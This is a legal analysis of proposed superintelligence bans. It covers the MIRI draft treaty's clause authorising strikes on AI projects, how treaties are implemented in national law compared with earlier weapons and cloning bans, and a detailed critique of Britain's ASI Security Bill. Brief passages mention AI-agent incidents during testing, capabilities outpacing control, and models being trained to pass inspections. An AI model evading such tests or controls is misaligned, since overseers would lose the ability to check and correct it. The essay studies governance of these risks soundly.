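Article XII of the MIRI draft permits "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, seizing chips and destroying hardware by military force. A party may take them when it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying, or is about to try, to build ASI in violation of the treaty's rules. The target need not be a party to the treaty. Except in emergencies, the party taking action must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must use no more force than necessary, publish its reasons and conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat has ended. It may not use the operation to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

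Nobody has to approve an attack in advance. The Council reviews it afterwards and, under *Article XII* of the book's version, also reports to the conference of all parties. Under the MIRI draft, China could therefore refuse a challenge inspection of a Chinese data centre but could not veto a US decision to bomb it. The United States could then block any finding that the bombing was unjustified. The draft adds to the danger by presuming that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to build ASI. The proportionality requirement should protect a harmless weather model, but the attacker makes the first judgement of what is proportionate.

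Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. Bombing a data centre clearly falls under this ban, and a cyber operation that physically wrecks equipment probably does too. The Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

Article XII relies on self-defence, but Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, though the International Court of Justice left that question open in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). These lawyers often cite the American statesman Daniel Webster's 1841 standard, under which the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might eventually produce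 a machine that might attack people falls far short of that standard.

Scher and colleagues argue that ASI could appear so quickly, and do so much harm, that states may have to act early in self-defence. If they are right, a state that waited for an attack would be unable to defend itself. Governments have made similar arguments about nuclear weapons, with little legal success. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and said that Iraq would have used it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

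The precedents the drafters cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. The Security Council did not expressly authorise any of these. They show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but they are poor evidence that the law allows it.

A treaty cannot remove this problem just by declaring such attacks lawful, because Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other agreement. Parties could argue that joining the treaty meant consenting in advance to attacks on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes. But the Union's assembly must decide to intervene, while Article XII lets one state act on its own judgement. Consent also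 cannot justify attacking a country that never joined.

The Security Council offers a firmer legal basis. It can declare a threat to peace before any armed attack, impose sanctions on countries outside the treaty and authorise force. It imposed sanctions on North Korea after the 2006 nuclear test, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision. The Council could therefore act against a small state that no permanent member protects, but not against the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build ASI.

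The clause could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, possibly because of a false alarm. A government that expected such an attack would have good reason to hide its chips or put them underground, which would make verification harder.

Scher and colleagues reply that a government convinced that a rival was about to cause human extinction would attack whether or not a treaty allowed it. Article XII would make such an attack less likely by requiring other measures first, and would limit what the attacker may do. They also think an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and that the short deadlines for complaints would encourage states to wait for a ruling. MIRI presents the whole agreement as a way to avert military conflict by giving frightened governments alternatives.

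This reply is persuasive about governments that already share MIRI's fears, because for them the clause mostly adds restrictions, but the clause also gives an excuse to any government that wants to cripple a rival's economy. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe, since few leaders could keep it after foreign missiles had hit their country. Negotiators could keep the restrictions without the authorisation by stating that the treaty creates no new right to use force, while still requiring any state that attacks an AI project to publish its evidence, stop when the threat ends and submit to a review. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty might leave force unmentioned, as similar agreements often do, but they included it because they consider deterrence essential to the ban.

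## How does a treaty become law inside a country, and how well has that worked for earlier bans?

Companies and researchers, rather than armies, would probably commit most violations of a superintelligence ban, so governments would enforce it mainly through police and courts. Ratifying a treaty would not by itself give police and courts a law to enforce. Suppose Brazil ratified the MIRI draft and a company in São Paulo then exceeded the draft's training limit. Brazil would have broken its promise to the other parties, but no prosecutor could charge the company unless Brazilian law also contained the limit.

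### Monist and dualist systems

Countries bring treaties into national law in two main ways. In a dualist system, such as Britain, Canada, Australia or India, a treaty doesn't change anyone's rights or duties at home until the legislature passes a statute. This requirement protects parliament's power to make law. Ministers in these countries can usually ratify treaties themselves, so without it they could change the law by agreement with foreign governments, without their own legislators' consent.

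In a monist system, a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of national law. Dutch courts, for example, can apply some treaty provisions directly and must refuse to apply a Dutch statute that conflicts with them. Many countries mix this approach with the dualist one, which requires legislation to bring a treaty into national law.

Even in a monist system, a judge can use a treaty provision to decide a case only if the provision is self-executing, meaning complete enough to apply without further legislation. A single verb can determine whether it is. In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), the US Supreme Court considered the treaty under which Spain ceded Florida to the United States. The English text said that Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", which the Court read as a promise that Congress would confirm them. Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the Court took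 account of the Spanish text, which said that the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed", and held that the treaty protected the owners without any action by Congress.

Most clauses in the draft treaties banning superintelligence are promises to act later, such as the 2023 draft's promise to prohibit large training runs. A few might take effect without a new national law. For example, a Dutch judge might rely on the MIRI draft's whistleblower rule to refuse to enforce a contract that forbids an employee to report a breach.

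### Why even monist countries need a statute

Even a self-executing treaty would rarely be enough to send anyone to prison, because treaties seldom define a crime and set a penalty. The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land". But in *The Over the Top* (1925), a case about a ship that sold whisky off the American coast during Prohibition, a federal judge wrote that no treaty is self-executing in criminal law.

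A statute also has to fund the regulator, since legislatures control budgets, and give its staff the legal power to enter private data centres. Staff who entered without that power would be trespassing, and a court might throw out whatever they found.

The United Nations guide to implementing the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, also concludes that all parties need national measures, whether their systems are monist or dualist. This is because the convention sets no penalties, gives no details of the controls on transfers and names no authority to run them.

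A country that fails to pass these laws cannot use its constitution as an excuse, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) bars a party from citing its own law to justify failing to carry out a treaty. In 2004, for example, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners because American officials had violated their right to contact their consulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that this judgment bound the United States internationally, but held that it did not bind Texas without a statute from Congress. Texas executed José Medellín that August. The International Court later ruled that the United States had breached its order to delay the execution.

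The same could happen under an AI treaty. If a legislature rejected the implementing bill after ratification, the country would be in breach while its companies could still legally train the AI systems it had agreed to ban. Britain tends to avoid this by legislating first, and passed its Chemical Weapons Act shortly before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996. The United States ratified that treaty in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing law until October 1998. An eighteen-month delay would be a serious problem under the MIRI draft, which gives states 120 days to move their chips into monitored facilities.

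### Three ways to make states legislate

Earlier bans on weapons differ in how much they tell states about the laws they must pass.

| | Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII (1993) | Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | States that join | States that join | All UN members |
| Criminal law | Not mentioned | Required for anything the treaty forbids to states | Laws against private weapons programmes |
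| Citizens abroad | Not mentioned | Criminal law must cover them | Not mentioned |
| National authority | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
| Reports on new laws | Not mentioned | Required | Reports to a UN committee |

According to the United Nations guide, Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention was the first provision in an arms treaty to directly require domestic legislation. It requires each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the forbidden activities. No agreed checklist of these measures exists, so a reluctant government can decide that its existing laws are enough and no further measures are "necessary".

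Pearson and Sims (1998), in *National Implementation Measures*, cite the March 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground as evidence that countries need criminal laws of this kind. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin. Prosecutors could charge them with murder, but Japan's parliament did not pass a law specifically against making sarin until the following month. A law against ASI would also have to punish preparation.

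The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures* gives the much fuller text that diplomats agreed on for chemical weapons. Each party must pass criminal laws that forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids states to do. It must apply those laws to its citizens anywhere in the world and give other parties legal assistance. It must also set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the other parties and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty.

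An AI treaty could copy most of this article, but the article's duty to punish conduct abroad covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings, not companies. That gap would matter more for AI. If an AI treaty used the same wording and an American company had a foreign subsidiary train a forbidden model in a country outside the treaty, the United States would have to make this a crime for any American citizens who took part, but not for the subsidiary.

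The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose duties on every UN member without ratification. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, explains that states must pass laws against the development, acquisition or transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by "non-state actors". A similar resolution on superintelligence could require all 193 UN members to ban private projects. Because private companies lead AI development, it would cover the most advanced projects known today.

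An ASI resolution modeled on Security Council Resolution 1540 would leave governments free to build ASI themselves. The Council's five permanent members could accept Resolution 1540 partly because it left their own nuclear weapons alone. The United States or China could veto a version that covered government ASI projects. Smaller countries might object, as Pakistan and others did in 2004, that the Council was acting as a legislature for the whole world.

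### How many countries have passed the laws?

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) compares each party's laws with seven minimum requirements. These include definitions, prohibitions, penalties and the extension of criminal law to citizens abroad.

| Legislation | Parties in 2013 | Parties in July 2025 |
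|---|---|---|
| Covers all the minimum requirements | 107 | 130 |
| Covers some of them | 35 | 36 |
| None, or none reported | 47 | 27 |
| Total | 189 | 193 |

After 28 years, about two thirds of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have all the minimum laws. The number has risen by just under two a year since 2013, and at that rate the remaining 63 countries would need another 33 years. More countries, 150 in all, report full criminal penalties for violating the central prohibition. Governments report these figures themselves, and only nine of the 27 countries with no reported legislation answered the OPCW's latest request for information.

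For an AI ban, it matters more which countries have laws than how many do. All 23 parties in Eastern Europe have the minimum chemical weapons laws, compared with 25 of 52 in Africa. The United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have them, which is encouraging because each hosts large AI data centres or supplies essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, is not counted because it is not a UN member and has not been able to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iceland has only some of the laws. It is unlikely to be used for making chemical weapons, but its cheap electricity already attracts data centres.

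Countries have been even slower to update their laws when the treaty changes. In November 2019, the parties added new nerve agents to the treaty's strictest list, including the Novichoks, one of which attackers had used in Salisbury, England, the year before. The change bound every party from 7 June 2020. Five years later, it had taken effect in the national law of 82 of the 193 parties, and 12 more were working on it. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW that they had. A change can apply automatically where a country's law refers directly to the treaty's list, but countries that copied the list into a statute or regulation have to amend it.

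This is the most worrying part of the record for an AI ban, because limits on training would have to change much more often than a list of chemicals. If a country had written a training limit of 10^24 FLOP into a statute, one of the MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency limits could expire before parliament debated it.

The record on biological weapons looks worse. The Biological Weapons Convention had 189 members by 2025, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. But when VERTIC (2012), a London non-profit that helps governments draft laws to carry out such treaties, surveyed the legislation of 141 countries, a third had made it a crime to use biological weapons and only 24% had made it a crime to develop them. More countries, 61%, required permission to import or export dangerous germs and toxins. An ASI ban would depend heavily on outlawing development,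 which was one of the acts that countries in the survey had least often made a crime.

These figures are fourteen years old, and VERTIC's survey covered only nine countries from the UN's Western group, whose members tend to have more of the relevant laws. Some countries could also prosecute an attacker under general criminal law. The survey is therefore better evidence that countries neglected the early stages of weapons work than of how many could punish an attack today.

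No comparable success rate exists for Resolution 1540. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* record each country's measures, but a mark in these tables shows only that the country has taken a relevant step, not that it has met the obligation. In November 2025, the committee's chair said in a United Nations statement that 156 countries had named an official contact for the resolution. Another 37 had not, more than two decades after the Security Council made the resolution's obligations binding on all countries.

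UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that the committee had recently published a voluntary guide to national export controls, its first, and took part in 26 events to promote the resolution between August 2025 and March 2026. But in *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all states to fully implement* (2025), the UK government complained that objections from some committee members had kept the committee's experts away from such events. The Security Council can create a legal duty quickly, but the same rivalries that block a treaty can later obstruct the officials who help countries comply.

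### Why the laws are missing

Few of these governments have openly refused to legislate. Of the 27 countries with no reported legislation on chemical weapons, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft. The OPCW attributes the delays to more urgent priorities, elections that replace the ministers who understood the issue, disagreements between ministries, staff turnover and, in a few countries, a lack of lawyers who can write the bill. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned earlier drafts and plan to start again.

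The laws are also complicated. VERTIC's *Legislative Analysis Tools* list 163 separate measures relevant to the chemical convention and 137 relevant to the biological one. VERTIC adds that countries with very few chemical facilities are often unsure whether all the measures apply to them.

A country that still has no law faces little pressure to pass one quickly. The OPCW sends reminders, runs workshops and reviews drafts. In the year to July 2025, it also arranged a programme for four senior decision-makers from one country to persuade them that the legislation mattered.

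An AI ban would meet many of the same problems. A government with no frontier AI developers would probably see little need for a superintelligence statute, at least until a company wanted to move there to escape another country's ban. An AI treaty could put more pressure on such a government than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, by denying advanced chips to any country that had not passed the necessary laws.

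National legislation also does little to restrain a government that breaks its promises. The OPCW counts Russia among the countries with all the minimum laws against chemical weapons, yet Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Russia denies involvement. The Soviet Union was an original party to the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Statutes are better suited to stopping private companies, which are most of the problem while they lead AI development. But a government that decided to build ASI itself would control the police and prosecutors who were supposed to prevent it.

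### Human cloning as a ban on research

A superintelligence ban would have to restrict scientific research as well as chips. Governments have tried something similar with human reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with the same genes as another person. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Less than a year later, the Council of Europe, an organisation that promotes human rights, opened a protocol against human cloning for signature.

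The Council of Europe's 1998 protocol on human cloning prohibits "any intervention seeking to create" a human being genetically identical to another. This wording covers failed attempts, which a ban on ASI would also need to cover. Countries that join must provide appropriate sanctions for violations, but the protocol has no inspectors. About two dozen countries have joined, but not Britain or Germany.

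The negotiators left each country to decide what "human being" meant. The Netherlands declared that it meant only a person who had been born, which let it permit research on cloned embryos. This was tolerable because a country with a narrow definition did not put its neighbours in danger. If each country could choose its own definition of superintelligence, the narrowest one would put everyone at risk.

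A worldwide treaty on cloning failed, even though almost every government opposed cloning babies. France and Germany proposed one at the UN in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain, China and others wanted to allow. In November 2003, a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the issue. The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005, which called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and Britain and China voted against it.

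A similar dispute could prevent a treaty on superintelligence. Governments that agree to ban a machine able to overthrow them may still disagree about whether to ban human-level AI or automated research. Those that insist on a wider ban could then lose the narrower one too. However, a narrow ban is much riskier for AI than for cloning, because permitted AI research might unexpectedly lead to ASI, whereas allowing research on embryos does not by itself produce a cloned baby.

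The maximum prison sentence for reproductive cloning is thirty years in France, ten in Britain and five in Germany. The United States has no federal statute against it, though several of its states ban it.

Britain's law on human cloning shows how a definition can fail and how quickly a parliament can repair it. A 1990 statute regulated research on human embryos but defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg and involves no fertilisation, so in November 2001 the High Court ruled that the statute did not cover cloned embryos. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The country's highest court later decided that the 1990 statute had covered cloned embryos after all. A legislature could close a loophole in an AI ban just as fast, but only if it found the loophole before someone exploited it.

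Nobody is known to have cloned a human baby. It is hard to tell how much the laws contributed, because few people had a strong reason to try. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, so an attempt on humans would probably have caused many miscarriages and deformities. Cloning babies also offered little profit, and no country expected it to bring power over rivals. By contrast, companies expect enormous profits from AI, and governments expect military advantages.

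Cloning also has an obvious step to forbid, since nobody can produce a cloned baby without placing an embryo in a womb. British scientists can work on cloned embryos under licence as long as they stop before that step. AI research has no equally clear step to forbid. A large training run is the nearest equivalent, but researchers can improve a model without one.

China's first case of gene-edited babies shows what can happen when rules against research have no matching crime. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines forbade this, but no criminal statute specifically covered it, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021, China made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned embryos. The guidelines had not stopped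 the experiment, and the public learned of it only because a journalist found the clinical trial records online and He then described it himself. A company secretly building ASI would be much less likely to publicise its work.

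## What would a national statute say? The British bill as a worked example

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would create specific crimes, inspectors and penalties before any treaty exists. ControlAI wrote the bill's 42 sections with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Section numbers here follow the text ControlAI had posted by May 2026, four months before Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons.

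### What the bill forbids

The main offence, in section 7, is to intentionally do work designed to develop ASI or "facilitate" its development, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Section 9 separately bans deploying or operating an ASI system.

The bill regulates three kinds of precursor, with the strictest rules for research. Unlike the MIRI draft, it does not limit the size of a training run.

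Compute is the only precursor "resource" that ministers must regulate, and the bill provides for monitoring its use but not for rationing it. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers, which would have to record who uses their chips, how much they use and, if known, why. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspects of using its chips to commit an offence, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

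The precursor "skills" are breaking into computer networks, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if a system can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Developers must take the precautions that the minister prescribes, which must include filtering training data and not rewarding a model for dangerous behaviour. Before making these rules, the minister must explain to Parliament what threats the rules address and why they should work. The minister must then review that explanation at least every six months.

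The bill's last category is "accelerants", research goals that would make ASI significantly more likely or feasible. The bill names one, automated AI research, and section 14 bans anyone from intentionally working on it, even if they don't plan to build ASI. Leading companies already do something close to this. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a parliamentary committee a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

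Those companies might easily avoid the ban. It applies only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", and an AI lacks that autonomy if a person approves its goals, designs and methods before each material stage. An employee could give that approval by clicking a button. In the bill's rules on precursor skills, human involvement doesn't count if it is "nominal or perfunctory", but the rules on automated research have no such wording. ControlAI could fix this by adding the same phrase there.

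### A company that trains a coding model

Suppose a company in Manchester trains a model to write software. Hacking uses much of the same knowledge, and tests show that the model now breaks into networks without help far more often than it did before the training.

The intentional offence probably does not apply. Section 7 treats work "designed to produce a material improvement" in a listed skill as facilitating ASI, but this company designed its training to improve programming. The answer would change if it had deliberately trained the model on hacking exercises, even to help customers find weaknesses in their own networks, because an intention to produce benefits is no defence. Read literally, the section could expose a cyber security firm with no interest in ASI to the bill's heaviest penalties.

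Recklessness fits the facts better. Because the training materially improved a listed skill, section 8's presumption of a substantial risk applies. A prosecutor would still have to prove that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have been more careful. Breaking one of the prescribed precautions, for example by leaving hacking manuals in the training data, would be enough to prove recklessness unless the company produced evidence to the contrary. Following all the precautions would help the company but not guarantee an acquittal, since the court must also consider whether the company could have foreseen the risk and whether it ignored warnings.

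The company's position gets much worse once it has the test results. Until then, it can argue that it expected only better programming, although the overlap with hacking is well known. If it keeps training after getting the results, it is ignoring a warning, and the law would treat each further day as a new offence.

The bill does not specify whether the company can rebut the presumption of substantial risk. The rule about precautions expressly allows contrary evidence, but the presumption has no such wording, so a prosecutor could argue that the presumption is absolute. A British court would probably resist that argument. In *R v Lambert* (2001), most of the judges thought that a drugs law which seemed to make defendants prove their innocence should require them only to produce enough evidence to raise the issue.

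Section 22 offers a defence to individuals but not to companies. An individual must show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who had only cleaned the training data might be able to show this, but a head of training who read the test results and continued would not. The company could only dispute the allegation of recklessness or rely on the bill's self-reporting scheme.

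### Penalties and protection for people who report

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing, facilitating, deploying or operating ASI | Life imprisonment for individuals; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Pursuing automated AI research | The same |
| Ignoring the prescribed precautions | A fine that ministers set |
| Hiding information, obstructing inspectors or disobeying a notice | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
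| Failing to keep or report records about compute | A civil penalty with no stated maximum |

The 10% figure exceeds £18 million once a company's turnover passes £180 million. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore face a fine of £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. Over a year, the daily fines would add at most another 5% of turnover. A company that expected ASI to make it vastly richer might accept these fines, so the threat of prison probably matters more. When sentencing, judges would have to consider whether the offender was a director or senior manager.

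After a conviction for an ASI offence, the court must order the forfeiture and destruction of relevant models, data, code, research records and hardware, unless investigators need them. The bill makes no exception for innocent owners, so a cloud provider could lose chips that a customer had misused. The wording may also be too narrow, because it covers items used in or produced by the development or operation of "an ASI system", and a company convicted only of facilitation could argue that no such system ever existed.

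The bill handles accidental discoveries better than the MIRI draft, which promises no immunity for them. Ministers would have to create a scheme so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting such discoveries. To qualify, the Manchester company would have to show that it had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. The scheme would also have to reduce the liability of people who inform on someone else before investigators reach them. Whistleblowers would get anonymous channels, and retaliation against them would become a crime.

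The Act would come into force three months after becoming law, but ministers would have six months to create the schemes that provide these protections. For up to three months, a researcher could face a life sentence without the protected way of reporting that the bill promises.

### Inspectors and orders to stop

Under section 25, inspectors could enter business premises without a judge's warrant, copy records and test AI systems. They could keep the design of a test secret, which makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass. They could not enter private homes, although a home could hold sixteen H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Inspectors could also demand explanations, and section 37 would let prosecutors use information from inspections. Together, these powers conflict with the *Saunders* ruling on forced answers, so the bill needs an explicit bar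 on using such answers against the people who gave them.

The ban binds the government as well as companies, and section 9 has no exception for testing. An inspector who knowingly ran an ASI system to examine it would therefore technically commit an offence. A court would probably treat the power to inspect as permission, but an explicit exception in the bill would be better.

The Home Secretary could stop work without waiting for a trial. To issue a suspension notice, the minister must reasonably believe that someone has broken or is likely to break the rules, and that the work creates a material risk of contributing to ASI. The minister can issue an emergency direction without any breach if a precursor skill is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security and the minister reasonably thinks the direction necessary. If the coding model's results were alarming enough,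 the minister could halt its training the next day, before prosecutors could show that anyone had been reckless.

Oddly, the bill puts tighter limits on emergency directions than on suspension notices. An emergency direction lasts at most six months, and the minister must give Parliament reasons for renewing it. A suspension notice has no maximum length, and the minister does not have to report it to Parliament. The bill does not create an appeal against either. A company could ask a court for judicial review, but judges would mainly examine whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally, and would be slow to replace the minister's view of the danger with their own.

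### Weak points in the text

"Facilitate" is the bill's broadest word, and the examples in section 7 are expressly incomplete. It might cover a university that publishes a more efficient training method, an electricity company that connects a data centre, or a safety researcher whose technique makes models more useful. English law already punishes assisting a crime, but under the Serious Crime Act 2007 the person must generally intend to help someone commit one or believe that they are doing so. The bill would require only recklessness. Most such defendants would probably win in court, but a university's lawyers could not promise it that outcome.

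The bill also doesn't require official consent for prosecutions, so private individuals could bring them in England and Wales. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996, by contrast, requires the Attorney General's consent for its main offences. A campaigner who regarded all frontier AI as illegal could try to prosecute a laboratory, although public prosecutors could take over the case and drop it.

Much of the bill would have no effect until ministers wrote regulations. A skill or research goal becomes a precursor only when the minister specifies it. Without those regulations, prosecutors would have no presumption of risk in the Manchester case and could not charge anyone with pursuing automated AI research. The bill orders the minister to specify the skills and goals it names but sets no deadline, so a government that disliked the Act could weaken it by not writing the regulations.

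Regulations have an advantage in a fast-moving field because ministers can change them much faster than Parliament can change a statute. Most regulations under the bill would take effect unless either House objected, but those adding new precursor skills would need the approval of both Houses. That is reasonable, because they widen a crime that carries life imprisonment.

The text contains several mistakes in its cross-references:

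| Section | Mistake | Effect if read literally |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | It sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in 13(9) | Ignoring the precautions carries no penalty |
| 18 | It refers to section 14(1), but section 14 has no subsections | The penalty for automated AI research is open to dispute |
| 6(3) | It attaches the definition of autonomy to itself rather than to 6(2) | The definition does not apply where the bill needs it |
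| 6(5) | It requires a vote on regulations under 6(5) instead of 6(4) | Ministers could ban further kinds of research without a vote |
| 7 and 8 | They use the term "material improvement", but section 13 defines it only for its own purposes | The most serious offences rely on an undefined term |
| 24 | It gives whistleblowers immunity under "this Part", which is Part 4 | The immunity misses the main offences, which are in Parts 2 and 3 |

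Judges can correct an obvious drafting mistake. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords did so where it was sure what Parliament had meant, but it warned that criminal statutes may call for a stricter reading. A defendant accused of ignoring the precautions would therefore have a serious argument that Parliament had set no penalty. A competent drafter could fix all six mistakes in an afternoon, and a parliamentary committee would normally catch them.

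ControlAI may already have fixed some of them. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that the group published the proposed law on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced it. The September coverage shows very little sign of changes from the May text. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the definition of ASI with "capability" where the May text has "capabilities", which makes no legal difference and could be a copying error.

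### Work done outside Britain

Section 38 limits the offences to activities in the United Kingdom, but an activity counts if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. Researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters could therefore commit an offence if they designed a forbidden training run and directed it on computers in Texas.

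However, they would commit no offence if they moved to Texas and did all the work there. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 is much stricter. Its main prohibitions cover acts "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", and abroad they apply to British nationals and companies. A British chemist who makes nerve gas in Texas can face life imprisonment in the UK. If a superintelligence treaty copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on nationals abroad, Parliament would have to rewrite section 38.

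The narrower scope is easier to defend while no treaty exists. Prosecuting British engineers for jobs that are legal in California would cause a dispute with the United States and might lead them to stay abroad permanently. But the narrower scope leaves most of the danger in place, because an ASI built in Texas would threaten Britain about as much as one built in Manchester.

### How Britain would join a treaty

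To address danger from abroad, section 32 of the bill would require the minister to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. The government would have to convene or co-convene an international meeting of ministers at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament, setting out its negotiating objectives in the first report. A court might order the minister to publish a late report, but it would be very reluctant to decide whether the minister had negotiated hard enough, because British judges mostly leave foreign policy to the government.

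If negotiations succeeded, ministers could sign and ratify the treaty under the royal prerogative, powers that governments inherited from the monarch. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, they must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the minister must explain why the treaty should still be ratified, then wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can repeat this vote, so in principle it can block a treaty indefinitely. If only the House of Lords objects, the minister may ratify after giving an explanation.

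This gives Parliament less control than it might seem. The 2010 Act does not guarantee a debate or a vote, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Parliament also cannot use the procedure to amend a treaty, and ministers can bypass it in exceptional cases.

The Act generally does not cover decisions made under an existing treaty. If Britain joined the MIRI draft treaty and its Executive Council later lowered the training limit, Britain would have to comply even though Parliament had not considered the new limit. But because Britain is a dualist country, a British company would not have to obey the new limit until ministers or Parliament changed domestic law.

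If Parliament passed Sobel's bill first, it would still have to amend the Act or pass another one to carry out the MIRI draft. The bill sets no training limit, although a minister might try to prescribe one as a precaution. It also doesn't require chips to be moved into monitored buildings or expressly provide a power to admit foreign inspectors. Section 37 allows confidential information to be used only for enforcing the Act and exercising functions under it, which could prevent officials from sharing it with the treaty's technical body. If a later government withdrew from the treaty, these statutes would stay in force until Parliament repealed them.

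### The politics of the bill

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech for a new law. In the speech, Sobel described ASI as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Sobel conceded in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill might not produce an international agreement by itself.

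On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords wrote to Burnham in support. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They also asked Burnham to seek a treaty during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

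On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said that a ban was not the "right approach" but left open narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had described the government's alternative a day earlier. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) listed £115 million for biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents, along with security guidance and a bill to protect critical services from cyberattacks. He argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, all of which began in testing or development. This is a reasonable argument for better security, but Narayan also accepted that capabilities might advance faster than the means of controlling them, and better enforcement of today's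 practices would not solve that problem.

At the Labour Party conference, the minister, Narayan, also said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the necessary energy and data centres and because its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. Narayan therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

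The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train on material that it owns or has licensed. If it copies other material, the owners can sue, but the state is unlikely to prosecute. A company can also train abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training happened in Britain. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the minister's own aim, stated on 7 September, for Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI".

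The lack of data centres is a better argument against the bill, because a domestic ban would prevent little in the short term if nobody can train an ASI in Britain. But the bill would also apply to researchers in London who direct training elsewhere, and neither energy shortages nor copyright law stops them.

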